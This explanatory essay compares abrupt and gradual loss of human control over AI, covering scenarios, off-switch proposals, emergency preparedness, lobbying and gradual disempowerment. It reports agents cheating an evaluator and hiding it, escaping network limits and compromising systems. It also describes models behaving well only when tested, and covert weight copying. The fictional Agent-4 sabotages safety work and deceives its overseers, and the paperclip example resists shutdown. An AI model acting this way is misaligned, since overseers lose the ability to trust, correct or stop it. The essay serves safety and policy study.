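# Safety strategies for abrupt and for gradual loss of control over AI

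## What losing control of AI means, and how it could be abrupt or gradual

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the concern from the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity, to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research document that by 2025 the concern appeared in a California statute, a European Union code of practice and the safety policies of some leading AI companies.

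People who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously describe two broad ways it could happen. In an abrupt loss, humans lose control within hours to months, through an identifiable event or a few decisions. In a gradual loss, they lose it over years, as they delegate more to AI systems in many small steps and grow more dependent on them, with no single decisive event. The two scenarios favour different preparations, so it matters which one a government or donor has in mind.

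### The systems and the definition

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of the day, which can write, program and analyse rather than perform one fixed task. Training produces such a model by using computers to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer or an action. Most training and inference happens in data centres, which are large collections of networked, high-powered computers. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, acting on the web or handing tasks to other agents.

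The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It says people have lost control when nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The first condition excludes a stolen model that does what the thief wants, which is a serious problem but leaves somebody in control. The second excludes a malfunctioning chatbot that gives false answers, because its developer can withdraw it.

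On this account, loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but could not yet bring about loss of control. They also reported deep disagreement among experts, some of whom consider such scenarios implausible while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible.

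Some looser definitions do not require that recovery be extremely costly. The EU's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, similarly describes it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

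*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how AI agents behaved in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July of that year. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Under the looser definitions, one could fairly say that OpenAI lost control of its agents for a while, but under the strict definition it did not, because people stopped them without anything like extreme cost.

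The panel treated the episode as a warning about one route to loss of control. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to that framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They see a failure of corporate oversight, for which well-tried liability rules exist, and they think that talk of uncontrollable agents makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the panel also says that the immediate lesson is about neglected basic cybersecurity, and a company can be at fault for giving a misaligned agent the opportunity to pursue its goal.

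The strict definition is probably better for planning. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions lead people to raise false alarms over events that fall well short of loss of control, which breeds scepticism about real cases. If every breach by an agent counts as loss of control, the term no longer distinguishes the cases that would justify extraordinary measures.

The strict definition does not specify how control is lost. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter to active loss, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them. They exclude passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both and adds a third possibility, that humans deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

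### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes a sudden and a gradual pathway to existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The *decisive* hypothesis is that AI causes catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Existential catastrophe differs from loss of control, since a civilisation could collapse from AI-related harms while people still controlled every individual system, but her distinction applies well to both.

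Her example of the decisive kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about paperclips. Someone gives a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, the job of making as many paperclips as possible. The system has no malice, but it acquires more computing power because that helps it make paperclips, and it prevents people from switching it off because that would hinder the job. It gains control of factories and energy grids, and it treats people who resist first as an obstacle and then as raw material.

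The accumulative scenario is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens constantly. People live with these problems until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets, and riots follow. Citizens who have learned to distrust everything they see are hard to calm, governments facing crises at home cannot coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

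Kasirzadeh identifies three differences between these pathways, one of which is what starts the disruption. In the paperclip story, a single misaligned superintelligence starts it, whereas in the 2040 scenario many unremarkable systems do, each causing local trouble.

The two scenarios also differ in how disruption spreads. The superintelligence has access to practically everything, so its effects quickly reach every important part of society. The systems of 2040 each affect only a cluster of institutions. Trading algorithms destabilize markets, surveillance undermines politics, and the damage spreads between clusters only where they connect.

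The last difference is how the catastrophe develops. In the decisive case it accelerates in one direction, because more computing power makes the system more capable, which lets it acquire still more computing power. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with predators, whose numbers fall when prey runs short, whereas no similar limit holds the superintelligence back. In the accumulative case, society partly recovers at times, but disruptions worsen one another and its capacity to correct itself shrinks, until a shock it would once have absorbed breaks it. She compares this last stage to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

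Kasirzadeh attaches no probabilities to the two pathways, and she says the time axis on her diagram of them is purely illustrative. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, which would count against the slow pathway. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This only partly answers the objection, which is about recovery. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast and far, but the world recovered from it.

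### Speed, visibility, decision points and reversibility

The terms "abrupt" and "gradual" describe how quickly control is lost, but in practice they also carry other assumptions. An abrupt loss is supposed to be fast, obvious and irreversible, with a moment when somebody could have chosen differently. A gradual loss is supposed to be slow, hard to see, nobody's decision in particular, and correctable until late in the process. These four properties are separate, and a scenario can have them in almost any combination.

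Speed here means the time from the start of the process to the point at which people can no longer readily regain control, so it depends on when one starts counting. The 2040 story is very quick if counted from the night of the blackouts, but takes many years if counted from the first hijacked refrigerator. Stix and colleagues describe a similar pattern without general social collapse. They expect society to drift, perhaps without any dramatic event, into what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control. A catalyst, either a misaligned goal or a malfunction, then triggers the loss, which may be sudden. An observer who sees only this last step will call the whole process abrupt, even if it built up slowly.

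Humans could also lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how they could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any jump in AI capabilities or coordinated grab for power.

A loss of control is visible if the people who could act notice it in time, and even a fast one can be missed. Suppose an agent copies its weights to a rented server one night and then does nothing conspicuous for six months. The decisive part took a few hours and nobody saw it. This example is hypothetical, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists dormant copies on scattered devices among the things that could defeat containment. He also warns that some losses could outpace human decisions and be very hard to detect in time. The OpenAI agents' attempt to hide their cheating also suggests that detection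 could be difficult, as does the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, since a model may then behave well only when observed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

Slow processes can be visible. Kasirzadeh likens accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, which scientists have measured for decades. Gradual erosion of control might be harder to track because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, rapid growth and apparent prosperity could mask a shift in who or what steers the economy. That difficulty comes from lacking a good way to measure the shift and has little to do with its speed.

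A decision point is a moment at which identifiable people choose, and could choose otherwise. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, builds one into his very concept of existential catastrophe, which he thinks must be "the decisive moment of human history". Yet a fast loss may not contain one. Among Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss is a group of AI systems that fall into automated competition for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before humans can intervene. It would be over quickly, and there would be no meeting at which anyone had approved it. (The same example shows that passive or accidental loss need not be slow.)

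Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is close to the opposite case, because the decision is public and it is clear who made it and when. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. Any consequences may take years to appear. Publication is not in itself a loss of control, but it is a clear example of an abrupt decision that starts a slow process.

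The fourth property, reversibility, matters most to the definition and is the one people most often infer from the other three. Gruetzemacher's classification of incidents divides them first by reversibility, separating the definition's two cases. When recovery is extremely costly, there is an emergency to manage, but when it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only worthwhile options are to prevent the situation beforehand or change the conditions that would make recovery impossible. Stix and colleagues likewise separate severity from persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, so a fast and frightening event can be severe but easy to interrupt.

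Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that extensive delegation could gradually reduce human agency without any acute disaster, but argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The loss becomes existential only if it is permanent and no realistic way back remains, which requires separate evidence. This seems right, although people often treat any long trend towards dependence as if it were already irreversible. Gradual delegation is still a concern because it can become hard to reverse without a clear turning point. A ministry that has handed its casework to an AI system can take it back quite easily while its former caseworkers still work there. Ten years later, it may have nobody who knows how to do the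 work.

### Why the picture matters for spending

Whether loss of control would be abrupt or gradual matters mainly because money, attention and political goodwill are too scarce for governments and companies to prepare fully for both. Bengio and colleagues compare known spending on society's resilience to AI-related harms, a broader category than loss of control, with spending on AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for safeguarding societal systems total up to £4 million, while OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. The biggest safety pledge they mention, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, covers a range of causes, only one of which is technical work on resilience.

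Political goodwill can also run out, though it is harder to measure. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers from escalatory measures. Circuit breakers are automatic interruptions that trip when some measured quantity leaves its safe range, and operators can quickly reset them. Escalatory measures are deliberate containment steps that officials authorise and keep in place until the threat is gone. He thinks governments and companies could install circuit breakers now using fairly little goodwill. Escalatory measures need authorisation at the level of national security, and a minister who spends a year securing it may have little influence left for anything else.

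Some of these measures help with only one kind of loss of control, abrupt or gradual. A rehearsed plan for shutting down data centres depends on someone recognising and declaring an emergency, so it does nothing about the many small, legal transfers of decisions from people to machines. A yearly survey of how many consequential decisions people still make for themselves might detect those transfers, but it would be useless in a crisis that lasted a weekend. Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes centralised control for decisive risks from distributed monitoring for accumulative ones.

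The four properties are a better guide to such choices than the labels "abrupt" and "gradual". The speed at which control might be lost determines whether a committee can take part in the response or whether the response has to be automatic. If the danger is likely to be invisible, there is a strong case for funding detection first. Winning the trust of a few company heads and senior officials is very valuable if the outcome will depend on what they decide in one night, but almost worthless otherwise.

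## The case for preparing for an abrupt loss of control

People who expect an abrupt loss of control think a small number of executives and officials will probably determine the outcome. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and within them only a few people know what the newest model can do. If that model looks dangerous, those people and the officials they talk to will face a few choices, such as whether to stop using it and whether to slow down while a competitor is close behind.

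They will also have very little time. AI systems may be doing much of the research by then, so the situation could change more in a few weeks than it used to in a year. Nobody can pass a statute or negotiate a treaty that quickly, so in practice only options prepared beforehand will be available. Holders of this view conclude that campaigners should persuade the likely decision-makers before the crisis, and that governments and companies should build the emergency measures now. Either effort could fail without the other, because a minister will stop a data centre only if they, as minister, have the legal power to do so and take the danger seriously.

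*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) made an early version of this case for the US federal government, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. It borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness, where experts plan for threats without knowing exactly what they will be or when they will come. This strengthens the argument, because a government can accept it without believing that an abrupt loss is likely or predicting when it would happen, as long as it thinks that one is possible and that it could not improvise a response.

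### One committee's vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at roughly 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

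In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some safety research, almost as if the model had been subtly sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes have given false alarms before, and all the evidence is circumstantial.

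A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is only two months behind. They argue that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

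The AI Futures Project's story has two endings, which depend on how two committee members vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, questions them in isolation, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts Agent-4 down.

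In this story the committee could have switched the model off. Officials and OpenBrain had agreed in August on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. But the committee had no way to slow down without losing to China, because nobody had prepared an agreement that each side could check. Even in the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats consider a deal in December but do nothing, because neither government trusts the technical means of verifying it. So the story supports preparing international options at least as much as preparing emergency switches.

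The scenario illustrates the argument but is only weak evidence for it. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the AI Futures Project chose to make the outcome depend on a vote. The group does not recommend either ending. In the slowdown ending, humans stay in control, but the group notes that the superintelligence answers to senior company and government officials, which gives them power over everyone else's future.

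The authors have since revised their timing in both directions. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also listed predictions that had not come true, including that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which it did not seem to have done, and that leading companies would be as secure as OpenBrain.

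In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, is far enough ahead that its committee can decide for everyone. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises this scenario by giving OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain shuts down its best model on learning that it is misaligned. With rivals that close, a committee's vote to stop would halt only one company, and the others would reach the same point about a month later. The number of people whose decisions matter may still be small, but they would have to act together, which is much harder than winning two votes.

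The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action, whereas *AI 2027* was an attempt at prediction. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments therefore make the decisive choice years before any emergency meeting about a particular model.

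### MIRI's off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked mainly on technical safety research for two decades before turning to policy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team distinguishes a halt from an off switch. A halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to be confident that they can resume without risking catastrophe. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means that would let the world halt on demand.

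An off switch would consist mostly of monitoring and agreements. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the research, governments would need to specify which AI activities they permit, find ways to check compliance, and decide in advance how to deal with violations. The supply of advanced chips is the most promising thing to monitor.

MIRI imagines that a disaster might serve as a "warning shot" and produce broad support for a short pause, either in the United States alone or internationally. Governments would use the pause to arrange a stable long-term moratorium that still allowed narrower AI systems for biology and medicine. But the catastrophe might come without warning, and the infrastructure for a halt could take years to build. MIRI therefore wants governments to start building it before they agree that a halt is necessary.

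The Technical Governance Team compares this course with three others. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI first and control its development everywhere. Under a light-touch approach, governments mostly leave companies alone. Under a threat of sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. The team rates the risks of each as follows.

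| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and the ones for loss of control depend heavily on the team's belief that it is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. The team concedes that an off switch and halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

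The team also argues, independently of the table, that even people who oppose a halt should agree that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. Someone who is confident today that a halt would be a mistake might change their mind after seeing new evidence, but that would be of little use if nobody could carry out a halt. The same ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI projects would also help against terrorism and instability between states, which worry many people who do not fear misaligned AI.

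This is a good argument for some spending on preparation, but "uncontroversial" is too strong. Even if nobody uses the option, governments would have to track chips, inspect data centres and share sensitive information with rivals. Having the option could also change what happens, so someone who opposes a halt because they expect officials to panic has a reason not to give those officials the means to impose one. Somebody would also have to control the switch, and MIRI acknowledges that coordination concentrates power. It thinks the risk of authoritarian lock-in is relatively low if many countries build the switch together, and more severe if a halt comes after one country has won a decisive advantage.

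MIRI's allies also argue that the option to halt AI development will not last. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that a halt becomes harder every month because chips keep spreading and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. If this is right, the world could gradually lose the ability to respond to an abrupt crisis with a halt, without any single event marking the loss.

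### Detection, escalation and coordination

A government would use an off switch only after deciding to act. Before that, somebody has to notice the problem and tell a person with the authority to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines these earlier steps. It uses one of the looser definitions of loss of control.

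Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would give the best warning of it. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. The most serious gap is probably in escalation. They report that there are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to the question. An engineer who saw something alarming might not know whether it counted as an emergency or whom to call.

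For detection, they recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. Developers and researchers should make standardised tests more reliable, and governments should improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources.

They want developers to write clear escalation protocols and practise them in regular exercises. Governments should consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, and should give employees of AI companies protected ways to disclose problems. In *AI 2027*, the researchers' warning reaches the public because somebody leaks it to a newspaper. A protected channel might have brought it to officials sooner.

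Somani and colleagues also call for better coordination between developers, government departments and the state-backed institutes that test AI, across sectors and countries. They ask developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

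Most of this requires fewer resources than an off switch, and little of it requires people to agree about superintelligence. Some of the work has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception, and aims to get technical staff and executives to agree on responses before a crisis. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese standards committee TC260 has adopted a four-phase framework for AI that is already used for natural disasters and public health incidents. The harder recommendations require governments and companies to share information they would prefer to keep private.

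### Persuading the people who would decide

One way campaigners approach decision-makers is by publishing or running scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, gives policymakers several futures to test their policies against. *AI 2027* has had the widest reach. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. A scenario can therefore reach someone very close to the decisions in question, though this does not show that reading it changed what he would do.

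The data on private briefings are better, and most come from one organisation. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. Its staff meet politicians individually, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a public statement. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026).

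lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written with a co-author, examines the British campaign in detail. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose the conflict of interest. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. These came from more than 160 meetings, and about three full-time employees did the work. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed.

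That rate is impressive for an unfamiliar and rather alarming subject, and it is the best available evidence that briefings change what politicians are willing to say. It probably overstates how persuasive a briefing would be to a typical minister, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more sympathetic than those who don't. There is also no comparison group.

lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others and conclude that it recruited at or near the fastest rate. The comparison depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's total works out at about 94 signatories a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. Counting only Westminster reduces ControlAI's rate to about 70, which is still faster. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50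 MPs after sixteen months. The People's Pledge also had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and majority public support, so ControlAI's result is still good for a small team that started with none of these.

The statement says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It does not mention stopping a model in an emergency. A politician could therefore sign it sincerely and still hesitate to order a shutdown that would cost billions of pounds if the evidence were circumstantial.

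ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the statement as the start of a plan to raise awareness and build a coalition, and then to argue for prohibition. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and in March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which the Commons had not considered by May. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, although Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such private members' bills very rarely become law. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

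There is fairly good evidence that briefings lead politicians to state new positions, and some evidence that they lead a few to propose laws, but no evidence yet that they have changed a vote. The campaign also does not match the argument for it. If a few ministers and chief executives will decide the outcome, backbenchers who sign can affect it only indirectly, by helping to create legal powers and putting pressure on ministers.

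### Leaders who leave, lobbyists who pay and alarms that fail

One objection is that persuaded leaders do not stay in office. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, spent fifteen years building a group that peaked at more than 130 Conservative MPs but had 49 after the 2024 election. Company boards can replace chief executives even faster.

ControlAI's coalition has some protection against turnover, because it includes several parties and about half of its Westminster members sit in the House of Lords and do not face elections. A better reply is that persuasion should produce something that outlasts the politician's time in office, such as a statute or a working shutdown procedure. This makes the off switch more important, and it suggests campaigners should judge a briefing by what the politician does in the following year. Turnover also matters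 less if the crisis is near, though relying on that would mean guessing when the crisis will come.

Competing interests could also have more influence than those giving the warnings. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 such meetings with the technology department, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. The comparison with ControlAI is a little unfair, since ControlAI concentrates on Parliament, and a meeting is not proof of influence. But the argument depends on ministers, who mostly hear from the industry.

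*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* answers that leaders must understand that they and their families will personally die if development continues. Neither profit nor national advantage should tempt someone who believes that. This answer works for leaders who are close to certain, but few people are. A president who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from continuing, and a much larger chance that a rival will win if America stops, could take the danger seriously and still continue. The committee in *AI 2027* takes roughly this position. Better briefings alone would not change it, but an agreement that also stopped the rival might.

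The objection about credibility is that people who sound alarms too often lose their audience. In the story *AI 2027*, for example, people dismiss correct warnings about Agent-5 at the end of 2027 because earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes had not come true.

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the AI 2027 scenario's authors had postponed their forecasts. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes substantial errors in the coverage, and within three months the project's forecasts had become shorter again. The scenario's authors can fairly say that they never predicted 2027 with confidence. But putting a year in the title encourages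 people to treat it as a prediction, and a busy minister is more likely to see a headline about the delay than the correction.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this damaged credibility. ControlAI's list of signatories kept growing in the following months, which suggests the damage was not severe, at least among politicians willing to listen. The AI Futures Project publishes its mistakes and grades its own predictions, which probably helps with careful readers. Campaigners can reduce the problem further by making the case for preparation without giving a date, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* did. This is harder for people who believe, as MIRI does, that the chance to build an off switch is running out, because they have to convey urgency without being able to say when it will be too late.

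## The case for guarding against gradual erosion

People who worry more about gradual erosion expect companies, ministries and households to keep handing work to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply. They think most of these decisions will be sensible taken alone, and they do not expect a single emergency that a committee could vote on. They would therefore put less effort into persuading ministers and building an off switch, and more into measuring how much people still decide, agreeing in advance where delegation should stop, and keeping certain decisions away from AI systems altogether.

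### Christiano's account of slow failure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual image of catastrophe, in which a malicious AI takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether they should. Christiano expected better AI to widen this gap between easy and hard goals, so that society would increasingly pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Police forces, for example, would reduce the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures.

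For a while, people would notice such problems and correct the measures. But the corrections would become too complicated for humans, who would hand that job to AI as well. Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper". He doubted there would be a single point when everyone agreed things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. Voters might push for reform without knowing what to ask for, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because they would have no alternative to the system and the AIs doing nearly all the work would oppose any attempt.

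Christiano described what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what people intend. A more recent argument is in some ways more worrying because it applies even if they succeed.

### How institutions could stop needing people

That argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It begins with the question of why large institutions serve people. Its answer is that they do so partly because people have explicit controls over them, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and the compliance of most of the population. Culture has so far needed human minds to create ideas and pass them on. An institution that mistreats the people it depends on usually suffers for it eventually.

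Companies, governments and culture depend less on people when AI can do the same work more cheaply. Companies that keep their staff lose customers to rivals that replace theirs with AI, whatever the owners think of automation. As wages fall relative to the rest of the economy, consumers have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies and runs its offices and army with AI has less to fear from strikes, tax revolts or mutinies. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, ideas can spread without being good for the people who hold them.

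David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applied this reasoning to democracy in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks liberal democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This history is contestable, since ideas and popular movements mattered too, but his argument requires only that rulers' dependence on the population has been one important protection.

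The economy, the state and culture are all losing their dependence on people at the same time, for the same reason, so we can't count on one to correct another. If workers lose their bargaining power, for instance, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money, but the state might also become less responsive to people. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit calls it a shell game when people answer a concern about one institution by pointing to another, even though each answer is reasonable alone. When he explains why the state might become less responsive, they answer that democratic culture will protect it, and when he explains how culture might drift, they suggest an economic or political fix.

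Losses of human influence over the economy, government and culture can also make one another worse. In a country where AI companies pay most of the taxes, the government might give priority to their need for land and electricity. The news and entertainment these companies produce could make that priority look like common sense, so voters would elect governments that loosen the rules further, and the companies' share of the economy would rise again. This could happen without anyone being deceived, and even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

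Solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their operators intend, would therefore not be enough. Some alignment researchers told Kulveit that future aligned AIs could deal with gradual disempowerment. He answers that a company or government will probably have built those AIs, in a society where weaker AIs have already made people less important, and that this process will influence whose goals the AIs serve.

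### Who would own the machines

The economic argument is probably the weakest part of the case. If humans own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and could be richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud answers that ownership has not always protected owners. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. He expects a long comfortable period, then trouble once a much larger machine economy competes with people for scarce resources such as land or energy. He gives a 70–80% probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but admits he has no decisive reason why humans could not keep collecting a small share of the proceeds forever.

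A critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AIs earned substantial wages, governments could easily tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. People would then have most of the money, so they would also determine what culture the AIs produced, and if AI exploited some people's psychological weaknesses, others would see the harm. The critic expects economic power to become concentrated in fewer human hands but does not expect humanity as a whole to lose it. This is plausible, and it matters for how loss of control is defined, because a world run by a few hundred owners is still under human control. But the tax depends on governments still wanting to collect it on the public's behalf, and whether they would is in dispute.

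Oil states are the closest thing to real evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government living on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state earns most of its income from oil and so has less reason to look after its citizens. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and subsidise their citizens generously. These two countries illustrate gradual disempowerment better than a poor country would, because their people live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains thoroughly democratic. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the order matters.

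### Why an off switch would do little

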